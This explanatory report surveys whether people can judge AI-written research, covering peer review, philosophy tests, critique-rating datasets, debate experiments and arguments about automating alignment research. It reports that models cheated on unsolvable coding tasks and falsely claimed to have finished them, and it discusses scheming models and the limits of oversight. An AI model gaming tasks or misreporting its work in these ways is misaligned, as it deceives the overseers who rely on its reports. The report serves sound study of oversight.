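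Newer models also make fewer mistakes for experts to find. In *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026), an agent made eight independent attempts to disprove a conjecture about how few different sums and products a set of numbers can have. Seven attempts produced correct proofs. The eighth was incomplete, and the model did not present it as finished. If models did this reliably, reviewers would waste less time on false proofs, but one case doesn't show how often it happens. As proofs improve, the remaining errors may become harder to find, and a reviewer who has checked many correct proofs in a row will be tempted to check the next one less carefully.

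Peer reviewers, the experts who decide which papers a journal or conference accepts, usually have little time. Kirgis and colleagues point out that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, asks its reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line. In 2014 and 2021, the conference sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second run would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. For example, if each committee accepts 25 out of 100 papers and they disagree about 25, each rejects 12 or 13 of the papers that the other accepts.

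A few AI-written papers have gone through peer review. Sakana, an AI company, submitted three papers by its system AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. The company then withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Another company, Intology, reported that the 2025 ACL conference on language research had accepted a paper by its system Zochi for the main programme, though humans helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

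Kirgis and colleagues consider such acceptances weak evidence of good research. A developer can generate many papers cheaply, submit them all and report only the successes. This is the same selection as in the example of Nora's ten drafts. Noisy reviewing makes it more effective, since a weak paper has a fair chance of getting a lenient committee. The acceptances are even weaker evidence of how easily AI-written papers mislead reviewers, because nobody established in advance which papers were sound. To measure that, an experiment would have to give reviewers AI-written papers with and without planted flaws and compare how often they accept each kind. No such experiment on peer reviewers appears to have been published.

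### Philosophy and ethics

The best-known test of experts in philosophy used GPT-3, a model that is now very old. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2023) trained it further on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers to each from the model without discarding any. Readers then tried to pick Dennett's answer from the five, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, readers of a philosophy blog 48%, and ordinary participants only slightly more often than chance.

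Familiarity with philosophy clearly helped, but specialist knowledge of Dennett added very little, and the experts did much worse than Schwitzgebel and colleagues had expected. However, the test was only about identifying the author, so an expert who mistook a model's answer for Dennett's may still have been right that it was a good answer. The result shows that, even in 2023, models could imitate a philosopher's style and positions well enough to fool specialists about half the time, but not that the specialists would have accepted a bad argument.

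In one of the two studies in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025), people rated advice from GPT-4o and from Kwame Anthony Appiah on 50 ethical dilemmas. Appiah is a philosopher who answers readers' questions in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". The raters judged the model's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. They saw no significant difference in nuance, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*.

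The 900 raters were lay people recruited online, Scientific American reports, so the study's expert was the writer, not the reader. A rating of "correct" means only that the rater agreed. The model's advice may have been as good as Appiah's, or lay readers may not have noticed what made his better, and we can't tell which from the ratings. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told the magazine that people should treat such claims with caution because the dilemmas are so difficult.

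*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* describes a 2023 pilot study with better-informed raters. People with knowledge and experience of ethical decision-making compared the usefulness of Appiah's and GPT-4's advice on 20 dilemmas from the same column. The researchers gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing so that differences in style would not decide the comparison. Useful advice can rest on a bad argument, so the study does not measure how well these raters detect bad arguments.

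We can therefore only guess how much an expert's knowledge would protect her in philosophy. Unlike a radiologist, who often learns the diagnosis later, a philosopher rarely learns that a position was right. She does know which arguments others have made and which objections they met. This should help her spot a familiar mistake in new wording, but help less with a new mistake. Her skill at finding gaps in reasoning should carry over better to new arguments, since a conclusion that goes further than its premises is a flaw in any subject. Testing either guess would require giving philosophers and lay readers the same model-written arguments, some with planted flaws, and equal time to judge them. No published experiment appears to have done this.

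## Can reviewers judge a conceptual argument that no experiment or proof can check?

The case that reviewers cannot do this reliably rests mainly on the record of fields where argument is the only test. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. People can judge some work by a single number, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. Most of science has no such number, but scientists can test a hypothesis on new data, and mathematicians can check a proof. Carlsmith calls the remaining work conceptual research, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. His main examples are philosophy, forecasts of the future and some political debate.

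Work belongs in this category if no test of it is available, whether the work is abstract or concrete. Carlsmith doesn't count Einstein's theory of relativity, though it was a great conceptual advance, because other physicists could test its predictions. A forecast for 2050 does count because, although it has a right answer, nobody knows that answer when a reviewer must decide whether to believe the forecast.

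Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of evaluating natural science and a weak one of evaluating conceptual research. Scientists reach consensus on many things, whereas disagreement in philosophy, politics and religion is widespread and persistent. Evaluation is also harder in parts of science where experiments can't settle the question. Economists often can't run controlled experiments, and physicists struggle to settle debates about theories that make no testable predictions. Even in philosophy, Carlsmith sees the clearest progress where formal checking is possible, as with proofs that certain requirements contradict each other. When two groups of careful people hold contradictory views for decades, at least one group has been wrong all that time despite reading the other's arguments.

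Alignment research has produced a dispute of this kind. Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the field, on his long disagreement with Paul Christiano, another prominent researcher. Yudkowsky says people have argued for ten years about which of them to believe, even though both are honest, and he expects an AI that might be dishonest to be even harder to judge. The field is young, so the dispute may yet end. Much alignment research is conceptual, such as describing how an AI system could become dangerous, criticising safety methods that nobody can test yet, and writing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

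Reviewers also lose a kind of evidence when the author is a model. Suppose a suspect, Bob, gives a detective a detailed, consistent alibi. She believes it partly because of the story and partly because she doubts that Bob could invent one so detailed. If Bob were vastly more intelligent, the same story would be much weaker evidence. Carlsmith points out that a researcher who reads a colleague's paper often has good evidence that the colleague was trying to get things right. Reviewers seldom know this about a model, so they have to rely more on the text. Even a good record of judging human philosophy would therefore not show that reviewers can judge philosophy written by a model.

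### Carlsmith's grounds for hope

Carlsmith still thinks that people have a real chance of automating alignment research safely. One reason is that reviewers only have to recognise work as good as that of the best human experts, rather than identify the truth at once, and AI systems can then do a great deal of that work. He says analytic philosophers agree reasonably well about what counts as a novel argument or a forceful objection, even when they disagree about the big questions, but he admits that the remaining disagreement is a reason for pessimism. The lower standard is enough for a philosophy journal, which can publish an excellent paper with a false conclusion and do no harm, but a company that releases an AI system because of a safety case needs the conclusion to be true.

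Carlsmith's other reason is that the experimental work can come first. Much alignment research is experimental, and he expects people to be able to evaluate it about as well as they evaluate biology or physics. If AI systems can do this part well, they can run many experiments on how to evaluate the conceptual part. For example, researchers could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and measure whether those people do better with an AI's help. They could keep a recent result out of a model's training data and see whether people outside the speciality can use the model to reach the same result. To test forecasting, they could train a model only on text up to a certain date and ask it what happened next.

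Such experiments would provide the known answers that conceptual research lacks, but they are useful only if their results carry over to arguments without known answers. People can only plant flaws they can think of, and the flaws in a model's own arguments may be different. A commenter under *Can we safely automate alignment research* on the forum LessWrong is more pessimistic, arguing that developers who make AI more capable can ultimately check their work against objective measures such as revenue, while only fallible human judgement can show whether a system is aligned. The commenter thinks alignment research may therefore be inherently harder to automate.

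### Errors that reviewers share

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute make the pessimistic case in most detail in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They consider a company that uses AI agents to study whether its next, more capable model is safe. The research ends in an estimate of the probability that the new model is not scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be compelling and badly wrong even if the agents were not trying to deceive anyone.

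Bowkis and colleagues call a task fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, though few people could write down a rule for it. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise if human judgement about it is systematically flawed. A company can hire more reviewers to reduce random errors, which tend to cancel out, but if the reviewers share a bias, hiring more of them only makes the company more confident in the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light waves. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in it, and they gave it up only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

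A safety assessment involves at least two judgments that no experiment or proof can check. Researchers can't put a dangerous system in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or small models trained to misbehave. Someone must then judge how much the substitutes reveal about the real system and combine all the evidence into one estimate. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to make mistakes in both judgments and give several reasons why AI-written research should make the mistakes harder to find.

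### How well the reasons hold up

The argument by Bowkis and colleagues is itself conceptual and has little direct evidence so far, so a reader has to weigh its reasons one by one.

Their first reason is that training on human approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. Wen and colleagues' experiments support this, although the size of the effect is in doubt. Bowkis and colleagues add that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of coding tasks that it could not solve honestly, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks 29% of the time. These figures show that models produce misleading work when they cannot succeed, but not that reviewers miss it, since the testers could only count the cases they caught. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, but expect this to change as tasks get harder to check.

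They also expect models to make different kinds of mistakes than people do. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not look for it. But several of the errors described earlier in this report are ones that people also make. GPT-5 dropped a factor from an inequality, and Claude concluded that no method could work after trying a few. A mistake can also be strange enough to attract a reviewer's attention.

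Cooper and colleagues, who built the dataset of rated conceptual arguments, report that models occasionally make a correct point "by accident" and then write text showing that they have not understood it. Readers can usually assume that a person who makes a good point understands it and will use it sensibly in the next paragraph, but this assumption is less safe with a model. Exotic errors may therefore be less of a danger to reviewers than ordinary errors that appear where a human author of the same apparent skill would not have made them.

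Correlated errors are a problem when people combine evidence. Suppose a reviewer gives a new model a 50% chance of being safe and then reads ten favourable papers, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. If the papers are independent, the combined ratio is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the probability that the model is unsafe falls to about one in a thousand. If all ten depend on the same theory of why models behave as they do, and would all have come out the same way, they count as one paper and the probability is one in three. A reviewer who treated them as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 300, even if every paper were correct on its own terms.

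Human researchers share assumptions, as the physicists who believed in the aether did, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI agents share more, because copies of one model have the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the same training data. An agent may also invent a flawed way of measuring safety, and every later study that uses the measure will have the same flaw. This is plausible, but they support it with reasoning rather than measurements. The case studies by Kirgis and colleagues offer slight support, since a second copy of the model judged the agent's papers more favorably than the human experts did.

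AI agents can produce more research than people can read carefully, so companies may press reviewers to hurry. This problem isn't limited to conceptual research, but the burden on reviewers is heavier there because no program can check its arguments the way Lean checks a proof.

Bowkis and colleagues also warn that safety arguments for very advanced AI may use concepts that no human can follow, a forecast for which they give no present-day example. Carlsmith agrees that there is a limit to what people can evaluate. He doubts that a huge team of average crowd workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even with the work divided into small tasks and AI systems debating it for them. But he thinks that at first, reviewers only need to evaluate work at the level of top human experts. They therefore disagree about timing. If reviewers can confirm that some AI systems are trustworthy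 before the arguments become too hard, those systems can help evaluate the harder arguments.

The final reason is that alignment lacks safe feedback. Physicists abandoned the aether because experiments exposed the mistake. This works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. In alignment, the experiment that exposes the mistake could be the release of a dangerous system. Carlsmith replies that people often predict what they cannot safely test. For example, he can be confident, before handing Bob a butcher's knife, that Bob won't stab him with it. But that confidence comes from long experience with Bob, and one of the disputed conceptual questions is whether an AI system's past behaviour is a good guide to its behaviour with much greater power. In philosophy, mistakes are seldom dangerous but may never be discovered.

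### A scale for rating arguments

The main evidence on the other side is Cooper and colleagues' dataset, which partly tests their claim that people can judge arguments even on questions they can't settle. They support the claim by noting that few of the great philosophical debates have ended, yet both sides often agree about which arguments are important, and that philosophy textbooks mostly teach arguments.

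It contains 951 critiques of 442 "positions", which are texts that defend a claim about a subject such as ethics, decision theory, the philosophy of mind, AI safety or politics. The positions come from books, blogs, student essays and other sources. Language models wrote some of the positions and 478 of the critiques. Human experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on the following scales.

| Scale | What a high score means |
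|---|---|
| Centrality | The position would collapse if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | The critique refutes the claims it attacks |
| Correctness | Everything in the critique is true, whether or not it matters |
| Clarity | A reader who makes an effort can pin down what the critique means |
| Dead weight | Much of the text neither argues nor explains anything |
| Single issue | The critique makes one point instead of several independent ones |
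| Overall | The critique refutes the position and is otherwise good |

Centrality multiplied by strength gives the share of the position that the critique refutes. If the product is 0.25, someone who found the position fully convincing should now believe it a quarter less. One position in the dataset recommends approval voting, in which people may vote for as many candidates as they like. One of the advantages it lists is that voters can be honest without thinking about tactics. A critique gives the counterexample of Alice, who likes candidates A and B almost equally and hates C. If she is confident that C will lose, she should vote only for A, so she does have to think about tactics.

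One rater gave this critique 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, and another gave 0.34 and 0.94. The products are 0.34 and 0.32, and both raters gave an overall score of 0.35. They disagreed about whether the critique fully refutes a minor claim or partly refutes a more important one, but they agreed about how much it damages the whole position. Cooper and colleagues found this ambiguity so common that they compare only the products.

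Several rules separate the quality of a critique from features that tend to persuade readers. An appeal to authority adds no strength, so a critique of dualism (the view that mind and matter are distinct) is no stronger for reporting that most philosophers reject it. A critique that says "X is wrong" is rated as strong as one that says "X may not hold" if both give the same reasons. A critique with one good argument and nine bad ones is normally as strong as the good argument alone, though it loses marks for correctness. An author therefore gains nothing by making more claims, which seems to have been the models' main advantage in the conversations about British politics. Raters who know the rules may still respond to confidence or length without noticing.

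### A bad critique that a model liked

One example is Aunt Dahlia's argument from the first section, an attempt to derive an "ought" from two factual premises: she believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true. The weak critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts and Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, rated this critique.

| | Centrality | Strength | Correctness | Overall |
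|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three experts | 1.0 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Everyone agreed that the critique attacks the core of the argument. Opus 4 also accepted that the first premise is "grammatically descriptive", but claimed that it "smuggles in normative content" because the belief is about what someone ought to do. This is wrong, because someone who thinks that nobody ever morally ought to do anything can still agree that Aunt Dahlia has this belief, just as an astronomer can agree that Tom believes the Earth is flat.

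The same person can't also accept the second premise, because that would mean somebody ought to do something after all. The experts gave overall scores of 0.95 to 1.0 to a critique that found the "ought" in this premise.

Opus 4 described the supposed mistake as "a well-known fallacy". It seems to have recognised a familiar kind of objection without checking whether it applied. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without thinking much. Showing the model a few worked examples made it reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these errors.

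A reader can reach the experts' verdict in a few minutes, without deciding whether facts can ever imply moral claims. This is what Cooper and colleagues mean when they say that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. But the example is unusually favourable to their claim, because the argument is deductive and three lines long. No similar test can settle whether Alice's tactical problem is a serious objection to approval voting, because that depends on how much honest voting matters.

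### How far the experts agreed

Cooper and colleagues measure the distance between two sets of ratings from 0 (identical) to 1 (the greatest possible difference). The overall score gets half the weight and the other scales share the rest. On the weak critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument, the distance between Opus 4's ratings and those of Emery Cooper, the main rater, was 0.73.

Caspar Oesterheld and Cooper both rated 209 critiques, and their ratings were 0.139 apart on average. On the same critiques, the ratings of GPT-5, the best model in the study, were 0.208 away from Cooper's. Two other raters were 0.159 and 0.151 away from her on the critiques they shared, compared with 0.204 and 0.211 for GPT-5. The experts were therefore closer to each other than the best model was to them, but still some way from perfect agreement.

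In a separate test, at least four experts rated the same 52 critiques without seeing each other's ratings. They then discussed their ratings in two meetings totaling seven to eight hours, and also in writing. They were supposed to change a rating only for reasons to do with the argument, not just because others disagreed. The table shows how far the ratings were from the group's average final rating.

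| | Distance from the average final rating |
|---|---|
| Experts before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Experts after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-5, because the average includes each expert's own final scores and GPT-5 took no part in the discussion that produced them. On the critiques that all six experts rated, the least accurate expert's first scores were 0.149 from the average, and GPT-5's were 0.153. This part of the test was small, so the small difference may not mean much.

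Most large disagreements arose because the experts had understood a text differently or disagreed about how much detail a refutation needs. Discussion narrowed the vast majority of these disagreements to within 0.3, still a wide margin on a scale from 0 to 1. The result that best supports the idea behind the dataset is that the experts largely agreed about how strong one critique was, even though they held opposite views about whether its conclusion was right.

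Three large disagreements were left after all the discussion. In one, the experts continued to find each other's reading of the text implausible.

Another concerned the claim that poverty does not reduce a person's freedom, because only other people's interference can. A critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removes their legs at birth. Both have the same limitation, so it seems odd to say that only the second is unfree to walk. The experts' overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling they found this intuition.

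The last case was about a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by moving people. The critique was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because the experts disagreed about whether anyone who made such a proposal would already have considered this objection and accepted the loss of that right.

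The second and third disagreements show the limits of rating arguments instead of conclusions. Cooper and colleagues admit that the intuitions people find compelling are often closely related to the conclusions they already hold. An expert who rates an argument built on such an intuition is partly rating its conclusion. Cooper and colleagues found this a much smaller problem than differences of interpretation, but they add that other raters might have produced a different result.

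Re-reading also helped. Before seeing the other experts' scores, Cooper checked the vast majority of her ratings again, and her distance from the eventual average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. Some of this improvement is automatic, because her own scores are part of the average. She could also consult the best models' ratings while she checked, but she felt they added little to a second look.

Each of the four experts took 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique, and the meetings took almost nine minutes per critique. That is more than an hour of expert time per critique, and most critiques are much shorter than a research paper. If conceptual arguments need this much attention, the worry about the volume of AI-written research is justified.

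### How close the models came

Cooper and colleagues also tested 42 models on a simpler task, choosing the better of two critiques of the same position. An error counted for more if the experts' scores for the two critiques were further apart. The average error was 0.173 for random guessing, 0.146 for GPT-4o, 0.090 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.080 for GPT-5. A company's newer and larger models generally did better than its older and smaller ones.

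This pattern is modest evidence that the ratings measure more than personal taste. If Cooper's scores reflected only her own preferences, there would be little reason to expect models that are better at other tasks to match them more closely. But better models may just be better at guessing what someone trained in analytic philosophy would say. The models did much worse on absolute scores. By one common measure of error, only a few of the best models came closer to the experts' overall scores than someone who gave every critique the average score of just over 0.3.

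Reasoning modes, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers, made little difference. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1's error went from 0.090 to 0.086 and Claude Sonnet 4's went from 0.098 to 0.112. Both changes are within the margin of error of about 0.02. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train these modes mainly on mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the answers, and that the skill doesn't transfer to conceptual questions.

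The result has other possible explanations. The prompt asked every model to think step by step, so even the models without a reasoning mode did some reasoning. The comparison also left out OpenAI's models, including the reasoning models that took three of the top four places in the ranking. Those models may be better for other reasons, but the result doesn't rule out that reasoning helped them.

These models date from 2025 or earlier. Cooper and colleagues already thought the best ones were getting close to the experts, and they planned to add harder arguments. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap. A narrower gap would make models more useful as judges, but it would not show that the experts were right.

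### What agreement among the raters can show

Six people rated the critiques, and one of them, Cooper, rated almost every critique. Four of the six had also helped create the dataset, and these four supplied 95% of the ratings. They had worked together on the rubric and on examples, so they probably shared many views about what makes an argument good. If they also shared a bias, they would agree just as closely. The dataset therefore can't refute Bowkis and colleagues, who are concerned with errors that all reviewers share. This weakness is common in the field. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* found that datasets of argument quality generally reveal little about their raters and draw them from a narrow range of backgrounds.

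The experts couldn't see who had written a critique, but Cooper and colleagues say that it is frequently obvious when a model wrote one. The model-written critiques were disproportionately weak, and the team's own long critiques were almost always strong. A judge could therefore score well by recognising the style without following the argument, which may have inflated the models' results. The style may also have influenced the experts, who knew their own prose and had seen many poor critiques by models. They might have marked down a good argument because it was written in a typical model's style.

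A different bias could have raised the scores of poor critiques. Experts found it hard to rate vague texts that only hinted at a good objection. As Cooper and colleagues put it, "It's relatively easy to read simple, obvious points into a critique". An expert may supply the missing step and give the author credit for it. A layperson can't do this, so expertise could make a reviewer easier to convince here. Cooper and colleagues suggest using positions whose critiques have to spell out more, so that readers are less likely to mistake a poor critique for a sophisticated one.

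Nobody tried to fool the experts, either. The team chose many of the model-written critiques because the best model judges disagreed about them or rated them highly, sometimes wrongly. The experts' low scores show that they could reject some critiques that had impressed a model. Critiques from a model trained against the experts' own ratings would be much harder to judge, and would show whether the experts' standards hold up under the pressure that Bowkis and colleagues describe. The clarity scale should help a little, since it lowers the score of an argument too obscure to refute.

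### From rated arguments to a conclusion

Cooper and colleagues also need the claim that judging arguments helps people reach the right conclusions. Their only support for it is that people usually approach philosophical questions this way. Their own point that few great debates have ever ended is evidence against the claim. If philosophers can tell good arguments from bad ones and still don't agree about free will, judging arguments one at a time is not enough to lead them all to the right answer.

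Part of the difficulty is that someone has to combine the ratings. The experts rated each critique as if the reader had not yet thought of any other. Suppose that a position faces five critiques and each one, on its own, refutes half of it. With the same ratings, a reader who began by fully believing the position should be left with about 3% confidence (0.5⁵) if the critiques are independent, but 50% if they are the same objection in five different wordings.

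Bowkis and colleagues describe the same problem for safety research, where the overall assessment can be wrong even if every paper is correct. They mention Bayesian belief networks, a safety engineering technique that diagrams how pieces of evidence depend on each other. Someone would still have to decide which objections depend on the same assumption. This becomes harder as the list grows, and a model can produce any number of objections that look different. The experts who rated the 951 critiques did not have to make this decision.

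## Does a debate between models help a judge find the right answer?

A reader who hears only one side of a question has to find the weak points in the argument herself. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a training method in which a second model looks for them. The two models argue with each other while a person only judges, and the second model gains whenever it exposes a weakness in the first model's case.

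1. Both models see a question.
2. Each states its answer, and they may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model told her the most true and useful things.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, so each model learns to win as often as it can.

Suppose two models, Alice and Bob, debate where a judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. The judge may change her mind at every step, and the debate ends when one side can think of nothing more that would change it, without anyone having listed all the merits of either place. If both models are strong, each has picked its best reply every time, so this one line of argument is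 evidence about all the arguments they chose not to make. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go can count the score at the end of a game between two masters, although she couldn't have judged any of their moves.

Irving and colleagues use prime numbers to illustrate how much debate could help a weak judge. Suppose Alice falsely claims that there are 26 primes up to 100 (there are 25), and the judge has time to test only one number. Alice has to split her total, so she claims 15 up to 50 and 11 above. Bob knows that there are only 10 above 50, so he challenges that half. Alice splits it again, and Bob again picks the half with the false count. After six or seven steps, Alice has to claim that a single number, such as 91, is prime, and the judge finds that it is 7 times 13. A count up to a million would take about 20 steps.

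The general result comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Let H be a judge with limited time. If Alice makes one statement x about a claim q and Bob makes one reply y, Alice can win exactly when

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1,

where 1 means that the judge sides with Alice. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". A judge who only checks a single answer can settle the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. If the debate may grow longer with the size of the question, she can settle everything in PSPACE, a class that is probably far larger and covers whatever a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. This assumes that both debaters play perfectly.

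### Why skill might help the judge

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the best strategy for both models is to be honest. Felix, the invented author whose wrong arguments convince 75% of the time, would then do worse against an opponent as skilled as he is. As both models improve, the liar gets better at hiding the flaw and the opponent gets better at showing it to the judge. More persuasive models make the judge more accurate if showing the flaw counts for more, but they make debate worse if hiding it does. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can decide this for a given kind of question.

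"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment that used images instead of language. Two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit, and a judge program saw only six of its pixels. With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate, an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing which pixels to show, and neither could lie about a pixel's value. The honest program won 88.9% of the time when the lying one had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% when the lying one could change its answer during the game.

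### Judges who have not read the text

In the first tests with human debaters, debates of one or two turns about a long text did not make judges significantly more accurate. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, let the judge question the debaters between turns. Debate then helped judges when the debaters were skilled humans, but not when GPT-4 debated instead.

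Michael and colleagues compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for one answer and replies to the judge's questions. In the standard version, the expert argues for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person who has to accept or reject one chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy.

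In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used language models on both sides and got better results. The debaters, in the main test two copies of GPT-4 Turbo, read a science-fiction story. The judges saw only a question about the story and two possible answers. Each debater wrote up to 150 words in each of three rounds. A tool marked every quotation that appeared in the story, and the judges knew to trust only the marked quotations.

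| Help for the judge | Language-model judges correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One model arguing for an answer | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The story itself | 92.5% | about 89% |

After a debate, human judges choosing between two equally likely answers were right 88% of the time, compared with about 78% after hearing a single model. The judges were also good at telling when they might be wrong. They were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those were correct.

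Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive by having each write up to 16 drafts, as Nora did with her ten, and letting another model that had not seen the story pick the most convincing. When a single model argued alone, this lowered the judges' accuracy because selection helped wrong arguments more than right ones. Khan and colleagues suspect that ordinary training had already taught the models to argue well for right answers, so arguments for wrong answers had more room to improve. In debates, the same selection raised accuracy, and the debater with the right answer gained a larger advantage as the debaters became more persuasive. This is the best evidence so far that competition can make persuasive skill help the judge. Jones and colleagues, who studied models arguing alone, suspect that the truth advantage will shrink as models get more persuasive.

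The verified quotations probably explain much of the success. Khan and colleagues admit that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge could never find out. Judges most often reached the wrong verdict because the debater with the right answer chose its quotations badly.

### Judges with the same information as the debaters

Khan's judges lacked the story, so a debater could help them just by quoting it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate also helps a judge who has the same information as the debaters but is less able. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated questions from nine sets. Some sets included a text hidden from the judge, while others covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, and the judge saw everything the debaters did. The judges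 were also language models, three weaker than the debaters and one equal to them, and all are now old.

Debate was better than consultancy on all nine sets. When the questions were about a text hidden from the judge, the judge did better with a debate than alone, though reading the text helped more. On questions without a hidden text, the gain over answering alone was small or absent. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better after a debate, and the improvement for Gemini 1.0 Pro could be chance. The weakest judge and the judge as strong as the debaters both did worse than when they answered alone. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the weakest judge could not use the arguments, and add that models are trained more to answer questions than to judge debates.

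Consultancy is also easy to beat, because the consultant defends a wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases in which the model argued for the answer it would have given itself, which is closer to everyday use. Judges believed a single model as readily when its answer was wrong as when it was right, so being convinced was no evidence that the answer was right (a likelihood ratio of about 1). When a second model argued against the answer, judges rejected wrong answers much more often. They also rejected more right answers, so for some tasks and judges the overall accuracy was lower than with a single model.

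The link between persuasiveness and accuracy was weaker than in Khan's study. Stronger debaters made judges slightly more accurate, and debaters did better when they argued for the right answer. But without a text hidden from the judge, this advantage did not clearly grow with the debaters' skill, and picking the most persuasive of four drafts did not make the judge more accurate.

### Judges who start with the wrong belief

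People usually have an opinion before a debate starts. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on ten scientific and technical subjects that few of them knew well, such as supersonic aircraft. About half of the people began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic airliners never flew. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a narrower point, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

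| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% (could be chance) |
| One model arguing for an answer | 51.3% | 48.8% (could be chance) |
| Debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped these judges, but the first row overstates how much. The group's accuracy started below 50%, the level expected from guessing, so it would have risen to 50% if misled judges had become unsure without learning the truth. Judges who heard a single model started about 10 points higher and had less room to improve in this way. An accuracy of 57.6% is also modest. The researchers wrote the true and false statements themselves, and no outside experts checked them. The votes did best, and discussion among the judges after a debate added nothing.

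Language models were less reliable judges. After a debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (possibly by chance), and the small Gemma 3 model's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to begin with a false belief, its accuracy was 13% before the debate and 8% after it. Carro and colleagues (2026) think that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, whereas these models already knew most of the facts. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) likewise report in the summary of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate helped only if the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

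Panels of judges had the weakness that Bowkis and colleagues describe, in which reviewers share their errors. The study put seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a panel and gave some of them true beliefs and others false ones. Judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. When the panel mixed different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, so disagreement moved the panel towards the truth.

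Rahman and colleagues (2025) held similar debates about COVID-19 and climate change, with people and models who held mainstream or sceptical views as judges. Carro and colleagues (2026) report that debate was also better than a single model in that study, though the gains for human judges were smaller than in their own study. Although the public disputes these claims, scientists have answers to them, so the researchers could check whether the judges were right.

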